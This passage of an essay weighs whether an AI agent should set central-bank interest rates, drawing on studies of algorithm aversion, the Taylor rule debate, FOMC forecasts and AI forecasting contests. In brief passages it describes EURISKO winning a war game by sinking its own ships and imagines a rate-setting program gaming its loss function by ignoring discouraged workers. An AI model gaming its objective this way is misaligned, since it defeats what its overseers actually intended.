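Although the model was far from perfect, it would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own predictions. Yet people who had watched it were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform them. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the group that had seen nothing and 2.49 in the group that had watched the model. People who saw only their own errors, which were larger, rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, against 2.70 in the group that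 had seen nothing, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers found the same pattern when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which humans made almost twice as much error as the model. They also found it when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's.

Learning from mistakes could not have helped participants, because nobody received feedback during the predictions that counted for pay. This weakens one defence people might offer for this behaviour, which is that a human, unlike a fixed formula, learns from mistakes. Participants in the later studies did rate humans as better learners, but they had no chance to benefit from that ability.

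Distrust is easier to excuse when a model does worse than people expected. Before seeing any results, people expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. Lowering their opinion of the model was reasonable. But they also expected to rank about 17 states exactly right themselves and got 2, and their mistake was to trust their own forecasts almost as much after seeing those errors.

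A survey in Germany casts some doubt on whether this double standard is general. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) asked a representative sample of 3,086 people how many wrong decisions in every 100 they would tolerate. Some answered about algorithms and others about human experts, for tasks such as judging job applicants and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. People wanted far fewer errors than they expected, but they did not consistently hold algorithms to a stricter standard. People may apply the double standard only when they see the errors happen.

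If a machine set interest rates, anyone could compare the monthly inflation figures with its published forecast. Voters would be like the group in the 2015 studies that saw only the model's errors, because the committee would no longer be setting rates and making visible errors of its own. Judging by those studies, confidence in the machine would fall after its first bad year, even if the committee would have done worse.

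However, the participants in those studies learned the right answer after each prediction. Interest rates affect the economy slowly, and nobody finds out what the right rate would have been. People might therefore blame an algorithm less, because its mistakes would be hard to identify, or they might blame it for every bad outcome. None of the five studies included such a delay.

### The wish for some control

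People accept an imperfect algorithm much more readily if they can change its answers a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told 288 people about a model that predicted school students' percentile ranks on a maths test, with an average error of 17.5 percentiles. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% used them. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% used them.

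A second study, with 816 people, varied how far they could move the predictions.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

A change of 2 percentiles makes little difference to a prediction that is typically off by 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control over the result, and very little was enough.

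People's wish to adjust the model did little harm to accuracy when the researchers limited the changes. In a third study, people completed a round of predictions, learned how accurate it had been and then chose a method for a second round. Those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as the 18.2 for people who left the model alone. People who chose to change its predictions as much as they liked were off by 20.3. Those who refused the model altogether and relied on themselves made the largest errors, averaging 24.5.

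People also want control over predictions made by other people. In a further experiment, being able to adjust the predictions raised the share of people who used an algorithm's from 46% to 69%, and the share who used another person's from 21% to 41%.

For interest rates, the nearest equivalent would be a committee that could move the machine's rate by up to a quarter of a percentage point. Its members would probably accept this far more easily than a rate they could not change. There is less reason to expect the same of the public, because the people who adjusted the predictions in these experiments also had to live with them, and voters would have nothing to adjust. But the Germans who accepted an algorithm's EU budget once politicians had to pass it may have been satisfied that somebody else had control.

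### Noisy outcomes and the hope of being exactly right

Some outcomes are so unpredictable that even the best possible forecast will usually be wrong. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found across nine studies with 4,820 people that such unpredictability makes people less willing to use algorithms. According to Chicago Booth, where both researchers worked, participants did tasks with different amounts of uncertainty and chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. Greater uncertainty makes every forecaster worse, but it led people to rely more on themselves. Some did so even though they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

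The researchers' explanation is that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12. People who feel this way will gamble on a forecaster who might be exactly right. Suppose one forecaster of inflation is always off by 1 percentage point, and another is exactly right half the time and off by 2 points the other half. Both have an average error of 1 point. The table also scores them by the square root of each error, which is one way to represent the feeling, and then by the square of each error.

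| | Average error | Average square root of error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady forecaster | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Erratic forecaster | 1 | 0.71 | 2 |

The erratic forecaster is better if errors are scored by their square root, but twice as bad if they are scored by their square, which is how the loss function described earlier treats a miss on inflation.

Whether it is an error to prefer an erratic forecaster for the chance of a perfect prediction depends on what the person wants. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) found signs of this preference across 16 studies, including some where only the accuracy of the prediction was at stake. Someone who enjoys being exactly right may reasonably choose the erratic forecaster. But people mostly want accurate inflation forecasts because they want stable prices and jobs, and gambling on a perfect forecast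 serves those aims badly.

The same preference could make a well-designed program look incompetent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that inflation will be 2% next year, a 20% chance of 3% and a 30% chance of 6%. Someone who wants the best chance of being exactly right will forecast 2%. A program that minimises squared errors will forecast the average, 3.4%, which is not one of the possible outcomes.

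Of the causes psychologists have proposed, this one gives the clearest reason to expect people to resist automated interest rates, because the economy will stay unpredictable even as AI improves. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti as saying that acceptance in such fields "is not a case of waiting until technology improves". But the prediction would be stronger if one person set the rate. People prefer a human forecaster partly because a human might do something brilliant, and a voting committee probably offers less of that hope than a celebrated chairman does.

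### Decisions that harm people

An interest rate rise puts some people out of work to keep prices stable for everyone. If people see that as a moral decision, they may object to a machine making it. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of this kind of objection, using decisions about driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked machines making these decisions, partly because they thought machines can neither fully think nor feel. The aversion remained even when the decisions had good outcomes, so better performance alone may not remove it.

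That does not make it irrational. Some people believe that only a being with feelings should decide who gets hurt, and would accept somewhat worse results for that reason. They have a large c and are making no mistake about performance. The objection is an error if it rests on the assumption that a machine without feelings must produce worse results when the evidence shows otherwise.

It is uncertain how far these findings extend to interest rates. In a courtroom or a hospital, the decision-maker usually knows who will suffer. When a central bank raises its rate, nobody can name the people who will lose their jobs, so most voters may not see the choice as a moral one.

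*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) cites research by Dietvorst and Bartels which found that people object to AI making moral trade-offs because they believe it looks only at consequences. This part of the objection also applies to central bankers, who focus largely on consequences when they weigh inflation against unemployment.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite of algorithm aversion. For *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. They told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from participants in an earlier study. Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm simply averaged earlier guesses. People could then revise their guess,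 and the researchers measured how far they moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

People estimated a weight, received advice, and could then revise their estimate. Their score was the fraction of the distance they moved toward the advice, so someone who moved from 143 pounds to 153 when the advice was 163 would score 0.5. The average was 0.45 for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 for people who thought it came from other people. People also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive.

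This fits the 2015 results better than the two papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in those experiments, people who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than the human. People seem to start out willing to use an algorithm and become wary when they see it fail.

The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm and their own judgment. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave less weight to algorithmic advice than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Central bankers also make forecasts as part of their job, and an automated system would replace their own judgment, whereas voters would be choosing between an algorithm and someone else's judgment. These results therefore give more reason to suspect bias in officials' distrust than in the public's.

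Experiments on economic tasks have had mixed results. *Blame the Machine?* describes one in which 130 graduate business students, asked to predict share prices, thought the same forecast was less accurate when it was attributed to an algorithm than to a person. By contrast, AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) reports that more than 1,000 study participants were quite open to using algorithms to choose shares or dating partners if they thought this would improve their chances of success. And when Antoniou asked people to judge answers to economic questions, they did not systematically favour the human ones. But the participants in these studies did not have to accept an algorithm's decision for a whole country.

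### What the combined evidence says, and what daily use has changed

A meta-analysis by Li and colleagues pooled 287 results from 136 studies with 119,358 people, all comparing AI with a human in the same role. On average, people accepted AI slightly less, by 0.15 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of AI would be higher than about 44% of the ratings of humans, where 50% would mean no difference. Individual results ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, so circumstances mattered far more than any general attitude to machines.

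| Circumstance | Change in acceptance of AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People see the AI as more capable than humans | +0.48 |
| The AI acts instead of advising | −0.34 |
| The task involves a moral judgment | −0.20 |
| The outcome affects others besides the user | No clear change |
| The AI is reliable | No clear change |

Adding up these figures is crude because they come from very different studies, but it gives a sense of scale. An AI that set interest rates would lose 0.34 for acting instead of advising, and another 0.20 if people saw the choice as a moral one. If people also saw it as more capable than the committee, it would regain 0.48 of the 0.54 lost.

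The finding about reliability is hard to reconcile with the 2015 explanation that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Perhaps people respond less to how often a machine is wrong than to whether they think a human would do better.

Another meta-analysis, by Qin and colleagues, covered 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. As MIT Sloan explains, the researchers theorize that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human and whether the decision needs to take account of someone's personal circumstances. They found that people preferred AI when they thought that it was more capable and that no personal treatment was necessary. A central bank sets one rate for the whole economy, so the second condition probably holds. People's acceptance of Milton would then depend mainly on whether they thought it was better at the job.

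Acceptance of AI has also risen over time. Li and colleagues estimate an increase of 0.02 standard deviations with each year of publication. At that pace, the average reluctance of 0.15 would disappear in seven or eight years. But many of the experiments used simple formulas that participants had never seen before, and people now use capable AI every day. They keep using chatbots after seeing them make mistakes, so a few visible errors evidently do not make people give up on a machine. However, chatbot users can ignore a bad answer, which gives them the control that people wanted in the 2016 experiments. People affected by a bad interest rate do not have that control.

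Daily use may also weaken the belief that machines do not learn from their mistakes. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might expect a machine-learning system to become nearly perfect in future, even if it had so far performed only as well as a fixed formula, but he had not tested this. If he is right, people would be more patient with an AI agent than with Friedman's fixed rule for the money supply.

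### How to tell bias from reason

People often judge an algorithm against a target when they should judge it against the human alternative. In a study that Chicago Booth describes, people stuck with their own forecasts even though they believed the algorithm's would be better, because the researchers had told them the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. It would be a similar mistake to reject a rate-setting algorithm because inflation missed the 2% target, without asking how far the committee would have missed it.

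You can test your own distrust with an imaginary record. Suppose that for five years Milton publishes an inflation forecast on the same day as the Fed, without any power over interest rates. Its forecasts are off by 0.6 percentage points on average and the Fed's by 0.8. If the numbers were reversed, you might treat the Fed's smaller error as a reason to keep the committee. In that case, you should also count Milton's smaller error in its favour, and explaining it away would be bias.

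The next step is to decide what record would change your mind. If 0.6 is not good enough, perhaps 0.4 would be, or ten years instead of five. If no record would be enough, your objection is not about performance, and you should be able to say how much extra inflation or unemployment you would accept to keep people in charge. If you can state an amount, you have a reason for your objection. But if you insist that there would be no extra inflation or unemployment because humans must be better, you are making a claim about performance again, and it has to be checked against the record.

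Passing this test would not oblige anyone to let Milton set the interest rate. Five years of forecasts would show how well Milton predicts inflation, but not how well it sets rates, because the economy would have been responding to the Fed's rate. Milton might also give jobs more or less weight than you would. And if its owners had replaced the underlying AI model in the fourth year, the current version would have a record of only a year or two. At present Milton has no record, so doubting its ability is not yet an error.

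## Judgment: whether people see what a system misses

A system like Milton could beat the Fed's inflation forecasts for five quiet years and still fail in the sixth, when a pandemic or a banking panic arrived. Many officials defend human control on these grounds. They accept that computers can do routine forecasting, but they expect people to cope better with events that nobody prepared for. Their argument has four steps:

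1. The economy meets events unlike any in the data.
2. A system fitted to past data does badly when such an event arrives.
3. People do better than the system at such times.
4. People should therefore make the decisions.

Whether the conclusion follows depends partly on how much is at stake in unusual times. Suppose a program's loss is 0.1 lower than a committee's in 39 quarters out of 40, but 5 higher in the remaining quarter. Over those ten years the program's total loss is 1.1 higher, so the committee is the better choice, even though it did worse in every quarter but one. An average forecasting record can hide this. But the example assumes that the committee does better in the bad quarter, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

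Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI and the Fed*, use the start of the pandemic to argue for human judgment. In March 2020 the Fed cut its interest rate to near zero. The latest official figures were for February, when inflation was about 1.8% and unemployment was 3.5%. At that inflation rate and with an output gap of zero, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 3.7%. The committee's members knew that shops, factories and schools were closing, and did not wait for the statistics.

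The formula failed because it had only two inputs and both arrived late. An AI agent that read the news would have had information about the closures as early as the committee did. So March 2020 is good evidence against letting a simple formula set interest rates, but much weaker evidence against letting an AI agent do so.

### When people's behaviour changes with policy

Past data can also mislead in the absence of any disaster, because people respond to policy. The American economist Robert Lucas explained the problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists call it the Lucas critique. Suppose that unemployment in some country follows this equation:

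unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

When prices rise faster than workers and firms expected, wages lag behind prices, and firms find it profitable to hire. Suppose people have expected 2% inflation for decades while actual inflation has moved between 1% and 3%, and each extra point of inflation has come with half a point less unemployment. A program fitted to these data would predict that raising inflation from 2% to 4% lowers unemployment from 5% to 4%.

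In the first year, the program would be right. Then workers and firms would start to expect 4% inflation, and unemployment would return to 5%, leaving the country with twice as much inflation as before and no extra jobs. The relationship in the data was real, but it depended on the policy that the program had replaced.

Goodhart's law describes a similar failure. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. For example, in the 1970s the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks avoided the penalties by helping companies borrow from investors through tradable bills, which did not count towards the limit. Growth in the official measure of money slowed,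 but borrowing continued.

An automated system could have this problem too. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson suggest that AI could track inflation through online prices and social media. If an AI agent set interest rates partly from social media, a trader who had bet on a rate cut could pay for thousands of gloomy posts.

Both problems also arise when people make the decisions. Lucas was criticising models that human economists had built and governments used. A central banker who had spent their whole career in a country with steady 2% inflation could easily make the same mistake as the program in the example. The British banks were evading a limit that people had set.

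The danger depends on the forecasting method. The ECB's machine-learning model bases its forecasts on similar past periods, so it cannot predict inflation higher than any in its data, even when current indicators are alarming. A person can work out that workers will ask for higher pay once they see prices rising, even if this has not happened for forty years. An economic model that includes workers' expectations can also predict this, and a language model can put the same reasoning into words.

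A fixed formula is easier to exploit than a committee because anyone can look up what it responds to. An AI agent may be harder to predict, though a rival with a copy could test it thousands of times to find its weaknesses.

### The dispute over a legislated rule

Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed from 2014 to 2018, defended judgment against Republicans in Congress who wanted the Fed to adopt a policy rule. At a hearing in July 2014, she said that committing to a mathematical rule would be "a grave mistake" and that no central bank did so (House Committee on Financial Services, *Monetary Policy and the State of the Economy*, 2015). She was happy to use rules as a starting point, and thought they could work well in calm periods such as the late 1980s and the 1990s. But she believed that any of the well-known rules would have made the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis even slower.

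The Republicans' bill became the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization (FORM) Act. Its text, in the Congressional Record's *Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act of 2015* (2015), would have required the Fed to publish a formula for its interest rate, including the coefficients, and justify any substantial difference from the Taylor rule. The Fed would also have had to calculate expected inflation over five years "with mathematical precision".

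In a letter to the leaders of the House of Representatives, Yellen (2015) cited a study in which Fed economists examined what would have happened if the Fed had followed the Taylor rule after the crisis and promised to keep doing so. They estimated that unemployment would still have been above 6% in late 2015, when it was actually about 5%, and that inflation would have been slightly below zero. Yellen concluded that the rule would have put millions of Americans out of work unnecessarily.

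John Taylor replied two days later in Economics One's *The Fed's Letter to Congress and the FORM Debate* (2015). He pointed out that the bill let the Fed choose its own strategy and depart from it, as long as it explained why. The bill's text supports him, because it allowed the Fed to set the formula aside when market conditions changed. Jeb Hensarling, the Republican who chaired the House committee, joked that the Fed could set policy by playing rock-paper-scissors if it wished. The House passed the bill in 2015, but it died in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *FORM Act of 2015* (2015).

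Taylor also complained that Yellen's comparison started too late. In his view, the Fed departed from rule-like policy in 2003–2005 by keeping interest rates too low, which encouraged the risky lending behind the crisis. If he is right, a fair test of the rule would have to start before the crisis, and the recession under the rule might be much milder.

Both sides were describing what would have happened under a different policy. The Fed's estimate came from a model of the economy and depends on how the model's households and firms respond to a promise to follow the rule. Taylor's claim depends on an even longer chain of causes, from slightly higher interest rates in 2004 to fewer bad mortgages to a smaller crash. The dispute shows why it is hard to learn from a single crisis whether people did better than a rule would have.

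### Officials' doubts about AI

Some central bankers now make similar arguments about AI. Edward Robinson, chief economist of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, said in a speech reported by Finextra that language models are "not yet capable of providing credible explanations for their own predictions". He prefers structural models, which describe how households, firms and the central bank affect each other. If such a model forecasts higher inflation, an official can trace the forecast to its cause, perhaps wages or import prices, and ask whether that cause still applies.

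Robinson therefore defends models that people can inspect more than he defends human intuition. He also conceded that central banks had to answer for their "collective failure to foresee the persistence of inflation after the pandemic". That failure involved experienced officials, structural models and a great deal of human judgment.

Elvira Nabiullina, who heads Russia's central bank, has said that AI is of limited use while the structure of the economy is changing because it learns from old data, according to Gazeta.ru. According to the same article, economists at the Bank for International Settlements have warned that the AI boom is making the signals central banks rely on harder to read. AI investment can push prices up while higher productivity pushes them down, and officials may misjudge the net effect. People face the same problem Nabiullina described in AI, since they learned most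 of what they know from an economy without much AI in it.

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and his colleagues are among the few critics who apply the argument to humans as well. In VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, they imagine an AI called BoB, the Bank of England Bot. BoB can learn from past events and from simulations of events people can imagine, and Danielsson and his colleagues expect it to handle both kinds much better than humans do. But crises tend to come from dangers nobody has imagined, and they think BoB will miss those "just like its human counterparts".

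Their example is the market for subprime mortgages, loans to Americans with poor credit records. Banks packaged these loans into complicated securities and sold them around the world, with hidden promises of support if buyers lost confidence. The risk was spread across countries, regulators and types of institution, so no official was responsible for monitoring all of it. A machine trained on those officials' records would probably have missed the risk too.

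This account supports the claim that systems fail in new situations, but not that people foresee them. Danielsson and his colleagues argue instead for keeping people because they can revise their aims when something strange happens. They describe EURISKO, a program that won a naval war game in the 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships so the rest of its fleet could move faster. A human admiral would have known without being told that this was unacceptable.

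A rate-setting program with a badly written loss function could do something similar. If the loss counted only inflation and official unemployment, the program could score well on jobs during a long slump in which millions of people gave up looking for work, because they would no longer count as unemployed. A human committee would see that this was not what the law meant by maximum employment. An AI agent given its mandate in ordinary language might also catch the problem, since today's language models are far better at inferring unstated intentions than EURISKO was.

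Danielsson and his colleagues were more worried about financial crises and bank supervision than about interest rates. They thought AI would be good for monetary policy, where they expected it to collect data and make forecasts for a human committee.

### Whether policymakers improve on their staff's forecasts

Researchers can test policymakers' judgment directly using the Fed's own records. Before each meeting, the Fed's staff economists give the FOMC a forecast. For many years, the committee's members also made their own forecasts twice a year, after seeing the staff's. If members know things about the economy that the staff missed, their forecasts should add useful information.

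Christina Romer and David Romer tested this in *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), using forecasts from 1979 to 2001. They looked for the combination of the two forecasts that would best have predicted what happened:

outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × committee forecast

If the committee's forecast contains useful extra information, c should be above zero. For inflation and unemployment, the Romers found that b was close to 1 and c was close to zero. Suppose the staff forecast 3% inflation and the committee then forecast 4%. Someone who had seen both numbers should still have expected about 3%, based on these results. The results for economic growth were less clear.

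Policymakers also seem to have acted on their own forecasts, since the Romers found that differences between the committee's forecasts and the staff's helped to predict unusual changes in interest rates. If so, the committee sometimes changed rates based on information it did not really have.

Christina Romer told the Minneapolis Fed that the finding was a "first pass" based on limited data. Later research found more value in the committee's forecasts. In *Do FOMC forecasts add value to staff forecasts?*, Ellis and Liu (2013) analyzed the forecasts of the regional Reserve Bank presidents and the governors in Washington separately. The presidents' forecasts of growth and unemployment improved on the staff's, and so did the governors' forecasts of inflation. Using a single forecast for the whole committee may have hidden what each group knew.

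Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years. The improvement was largest when the economy was weak or uncertain, as defenders of judgment would predict. Binder and Wetzel say that adjusting a model's forecast by judgment can introduce psychological biases, but may be especially valuable when an event has no close precedent (quoted in Unassuming Economist, 2018).

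The committee's discussions may contain more information than its numerical forecasts. In *The FOMC versus the Staff*, Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023) used a program to measure which subjects members discussed in almost 40 years of meeting transcripts and how worried they sounded. They compared these measures with similar ones from the staff's documents. The members' words helped predict unusually bad or good outcomes, especially for growth and unemployment.

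This is probably the best evidence that policymakers see something their staff miss. However, the researchers used a computer to extract it. If members' conversations contain warnings of a recession, an automated system could read the transcripts and use those warnings, and the members would then be advising the system.

Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs the median FOMC forecast* compared 142 pairs of staff and median committee forecasts from the years up to 2017. For growth in the following year, the two differed by only 0.21 percentage points on average, so the committee could not have made the typical forecast much better or worse.

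None of these studies compares people with a machine, because the staff forecast also contains human judgment. Fed economists look at several models and then adjust the results using what they know. The Romers' finding counts against the view that FOMC members have special insight, but it is compatible with the belief that experienced economists forecast better than a program alone.

A committee may also add value in ways that a test of average forecasts cannot detect. If a program is built to minimise squared misses, and its model assumes that the economy responds in proportion to the interest rate, it will respond only to the average forecast. It will choose the same rate whether inflation is certain to be 3% or has equal chances of being 1% and 5%. *Risk Management in Monetary Policy* (Cieslak, Hansen and Pang, 2026) reviews evidence that the Fed's policy also depends on how worried its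 members are about extreme outcomes, even when their average forecast stays the same.

That may be sensible, since a deep recession can do damage that a later boom does not repair. But a programmer could write a loss function that gives extra weight to disasters. The members' advantage is that they can worry about a danger nobody thought to include.

### The rule in 2009 and in 2021

The years 2009 and 2021 are natural tests of judgment because the rate implied by the Taylor rule was far from the Fed's actual rate, in opposite directions. The table uses rounded figures for the state of the economy and includes a common variant of the rule that gives twice as much weight to the output gap.

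| | 2009 | Late 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1% | 5% |
| Output gap | −7% | 0% |
| Taylor rule | −1% | 8.5% |
| Variant with double weight on the gap | −4.5% | 8.5% |
| The Fed's actual rate | 0% to 0.25% | 0% to 0.25% |

In 2009 the rule produced a rate of −4.5%, which the Fed could not set. People can hold cash, which pays no interest, so savers would withdraw their money if a central bank pushed rates far below zero. Some European central banks later set rates slightly below zero, but none came close to −4.5%.

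The committee bought huge quantities of government bonds and mortgage securities, a step the formula had no term for. This raised their prices and so reduced long-term interest rates, including the rates on new mortgages. Yellen told Congress in 2014 that the Fed started the purchases partly because rates could not go negative and it "needed a further tool".

Economists had already considered the problem in the 1990s. Taylor noted in his reply to Yellen that he had written about it then, and had proposed switching from an interest rate rule to a money growth rule when prices were falling. David Reifschneider and John Williams had designed another rule, under which the central bank tracks how far its rate has been above the one the formula gives, and compensates by keeping the rate low for longer during the recovery.

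So a rule could have coped with 2009, but a law passed in 1995 would probably have contained the simple Taylor rule, since hardly anyone then expected American interest rates to reach zero. Somebody would have had to notice the problem and get Congress to change the law during a crisis, whereas the committee could act without new legislation.

The rule's weakness lasted into the recovery, when its result depended heavily on which version people used. With inflation of 2% and an output gap of −5%, roughly the conditions of 2011 and 2012, the original rule gives 1.5% and the variant gives −1%. Following the original would therefore have meant raising interest rates while unemployment was still above 8%. This helps explain how Yellen could say that almost every rule gave negative rates in those years, while the Fed estimated that following the Taylor rule would have slowed the recovery.

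The Fed's policymakers judged inflation badly in 2021. It rose quickly from the spring, but they expected it to fall once factories and ports recovered from the pandemic, so they kept the Fed's interest rate near zero until March 2022. By then, inflation was above 6%, and they had to raise the rate by more than five percentage points in less than a year and a half.

Under the Taylor rule, the Fed would have acted much earlier. Doubts about the output gap make little difference, because the rule gives an interest rate of 7% even with a gap of −3%. The rule had the advantage of responding to inflation without anyone having to judge whether the inflation would last, which the Fed's committee misjudged.

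Some people, including former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, warned in early 2021 that government spending could set off high inflation. The FOMC knew about such warnings but found other arguments more convincing. The case for human judgment therefore depends not only on someone noticing a danger, but also on that person helping to make the decision and persuading the others.

The committee had also limited its own freedom in September 2020 by saying it would keep its rate near zero until the economy reached full employment and inflation was on course to exceed 2% for some time. That promise resembled a rule and contributed to the delay, so judgment was only partly to blame.

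The rule was right that the Fed should have raised interest rates in 2021, but 8.5% may have been too high. The Fed's rate peaked at 5.25% to 5.5% in 2023, and inflation fell by more than half without a recession. A sudden jump to 8.5% in 2021 might have caused one.

The Taylor rule responds to inflation in the same way whatever its cause, which could also have done serious harm in 2008. By July, high oil prices had pushed inflation above 4%. With inflation at 4% and an output gap of −1%, the rule gives an interest rate of 6.5%, while the Fed's actual rate was 2%. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September. A committee following the formula with that measure of inflation would have been raising rates sharply just before the worst financial crisis in decades.

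Judgment helped in 2008, 2009 and 2020, when finance or spending collapsed and the committee could respond with large rate cuts and new tools. It failed in 2021, when the right response was unpopular, although the evidence for it was already visible. These episodes therefore do not show that people are generally better than rules in unusual times.

### Machines that set interest rates in model economies

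Researchers have tried to build programs that set interest rates better than either the committee or a simple rule. In *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer used American data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how inflation and output respond to interest rates. They then used reinforcement learning to train a program to set rates in an economy simulated from those estimates. The program tried different rates and gradually favoured those that scored higher, losing points when inflation or output missed its target.

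The resulting policies did better than both common rules and the Fed's actual interest rates over the same period. When a neural network represented the economy, the best policies reduced the loss by more than 40%.

However, Hinterlang and Tänzer trained and scored the program in the same simulated economy. If the simulation misstated how strongly firms respond to interest rates, the program would have learned to exploit the error, which would have inflated its score. They also assumed that the economy would respond in the same way under the new policy as under the old one, the assumption that Lucas attacked. Their data ended in mid-2007, just before the financial crisis, and the case for human judgment rests on events of that kind.

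Later work on taxes dealt with part of this problem by letting simulated people adapt. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues built a small simulated economy in which workers gather materials, trade them and build houses for money. One program set income tax rates, while others controlled the workers and learned to do well under whatever rates it set. The workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods, but the tax program still balanced equality and productivity better than the standard policies the researchers tried.

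This is a reasonable answer to Lucas in principle. If simulated workers change their behaviour whenever policy changes, a program can learn to account for this. But real people may find ways of avoiding tax that the simulated workers did not, and someone would still have to check whether a policy that works in the simulation works in a country.

### Imitating the committee

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the FOMC using several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. One copy interprets financial markets' expectations, and another proposes three possible decisions. Three more play different types of committee member, who read the economic data and the Beige Book, debate the options and vote.

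The best version predicted 15 of the Fed's 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024. A system that always predicted no change would have been right nine times. But the simulated members also received the market probabilities for each decision and the real members' published forecasts, so the input already contained much of the information about what the Fed would do. GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of the decisions, though the researchers argue that its results came mainly from the debate.

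Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, gave their simulated committee less help and a harder test. Seven language models received the Beige Book, recent inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two interest rate decisions. The researchers told some models to give more weight to inflation and others to give more weight to jobs. They left long runs of identical decisions out of the test because those would have been easy to predict. After debating, the models predicted the Fed's choices more accurately than standard methods that also used language models.

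Neither experiment can show whether AI would set interest rates well, because both count the Fed's actual decision as the correct answer. In 2021, a simulated committee that voted at every meeting to keep the rate near zero would have scored 100%, and one that voted to raise it in June would have lost points for making the right decision before the Fed did. A system trained to copy the committee would learn its mistakes as well as its skills.

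Such systems could still help investors predict what the Fed will do. They could also help the Fed check whether its statements are clear, by testing whether a simulated committee draws the intended conclusion from them. To test judgment, researchers would need to score decisions by the inflation and unemployment that followed.

### AI forecasts of new events

Forecasting contests give better evidence about whether AI can handle unfamiliar events, because nobody knows the answers when the questions open. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

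A separate Metaculus comparison used questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points.

These results seriously weaken the view that AI can't go beyond its old data. The systems had to combine what they learned in training with current news, and they did this about as well as skilled people. Officials who described AI's limits even a year or two earlier were describing systems that were much worse at forecasting.

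The evidence on economic forecasts points in the same direction but is less secure. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson describe research in which language models imitated the economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey. The imitations were often more accurate than the real economists, especially when forecasting further ahead. But a model trained on text from 2023 may already contain the inflation figures for 2022, and Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson say that researchers need to confirm such results on events after training.

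If people and machines make different mistakes, a combination may do better than either. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson cite a large body of research in which forecasts that combined models, recent data and expert judgment were more reliable than any one method. But they also describe a study in which an AI system was more accurate than three-quarters of the professional radiologists tested, yet giving them its assessments did not improve their diagnoses overall. The radiologists had trouble deciding when to trust the AI over their own judgment.

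A central bank committee with a good AI adviser could have the same trouble. Its members would need to know which of their disagreements with the AI reflected real insight. To find out, they could record their reasons each time they departed from its advice and check a few years later how those decisions had turned out. With eight meetings a year, though, it would take a long time to collect enough cases, especially from crises.

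Good forecasts would still not prove that a system could choose interest rates well, because those forecasts assume the Fed will act as expected. The committee needs to know what inflation would be if it set its rate at 4% or at 5%, but it can check only the forecast for the rate it chooses.

Before each meeting, Milton and the committee could publish forecasts for several possible interest rates, and researchers could score the forecasts for the rate the Fed chose. This would be more informative than an ordinary contest. But the Fed mostly raises rates when inflation is threatening and cuts them when the economy is weak, so researchers could almost never test the forecasts for a rate cut during high inflation.

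## Accountability: having someone to question and remove

Some people would object that nobody could question Milton at a hearing or dismiss it, even if researchers could prove that it set interest rates better than the Fed's committee. They want accountability, which means that whoever makes a decision must explain it and face consequences for it.

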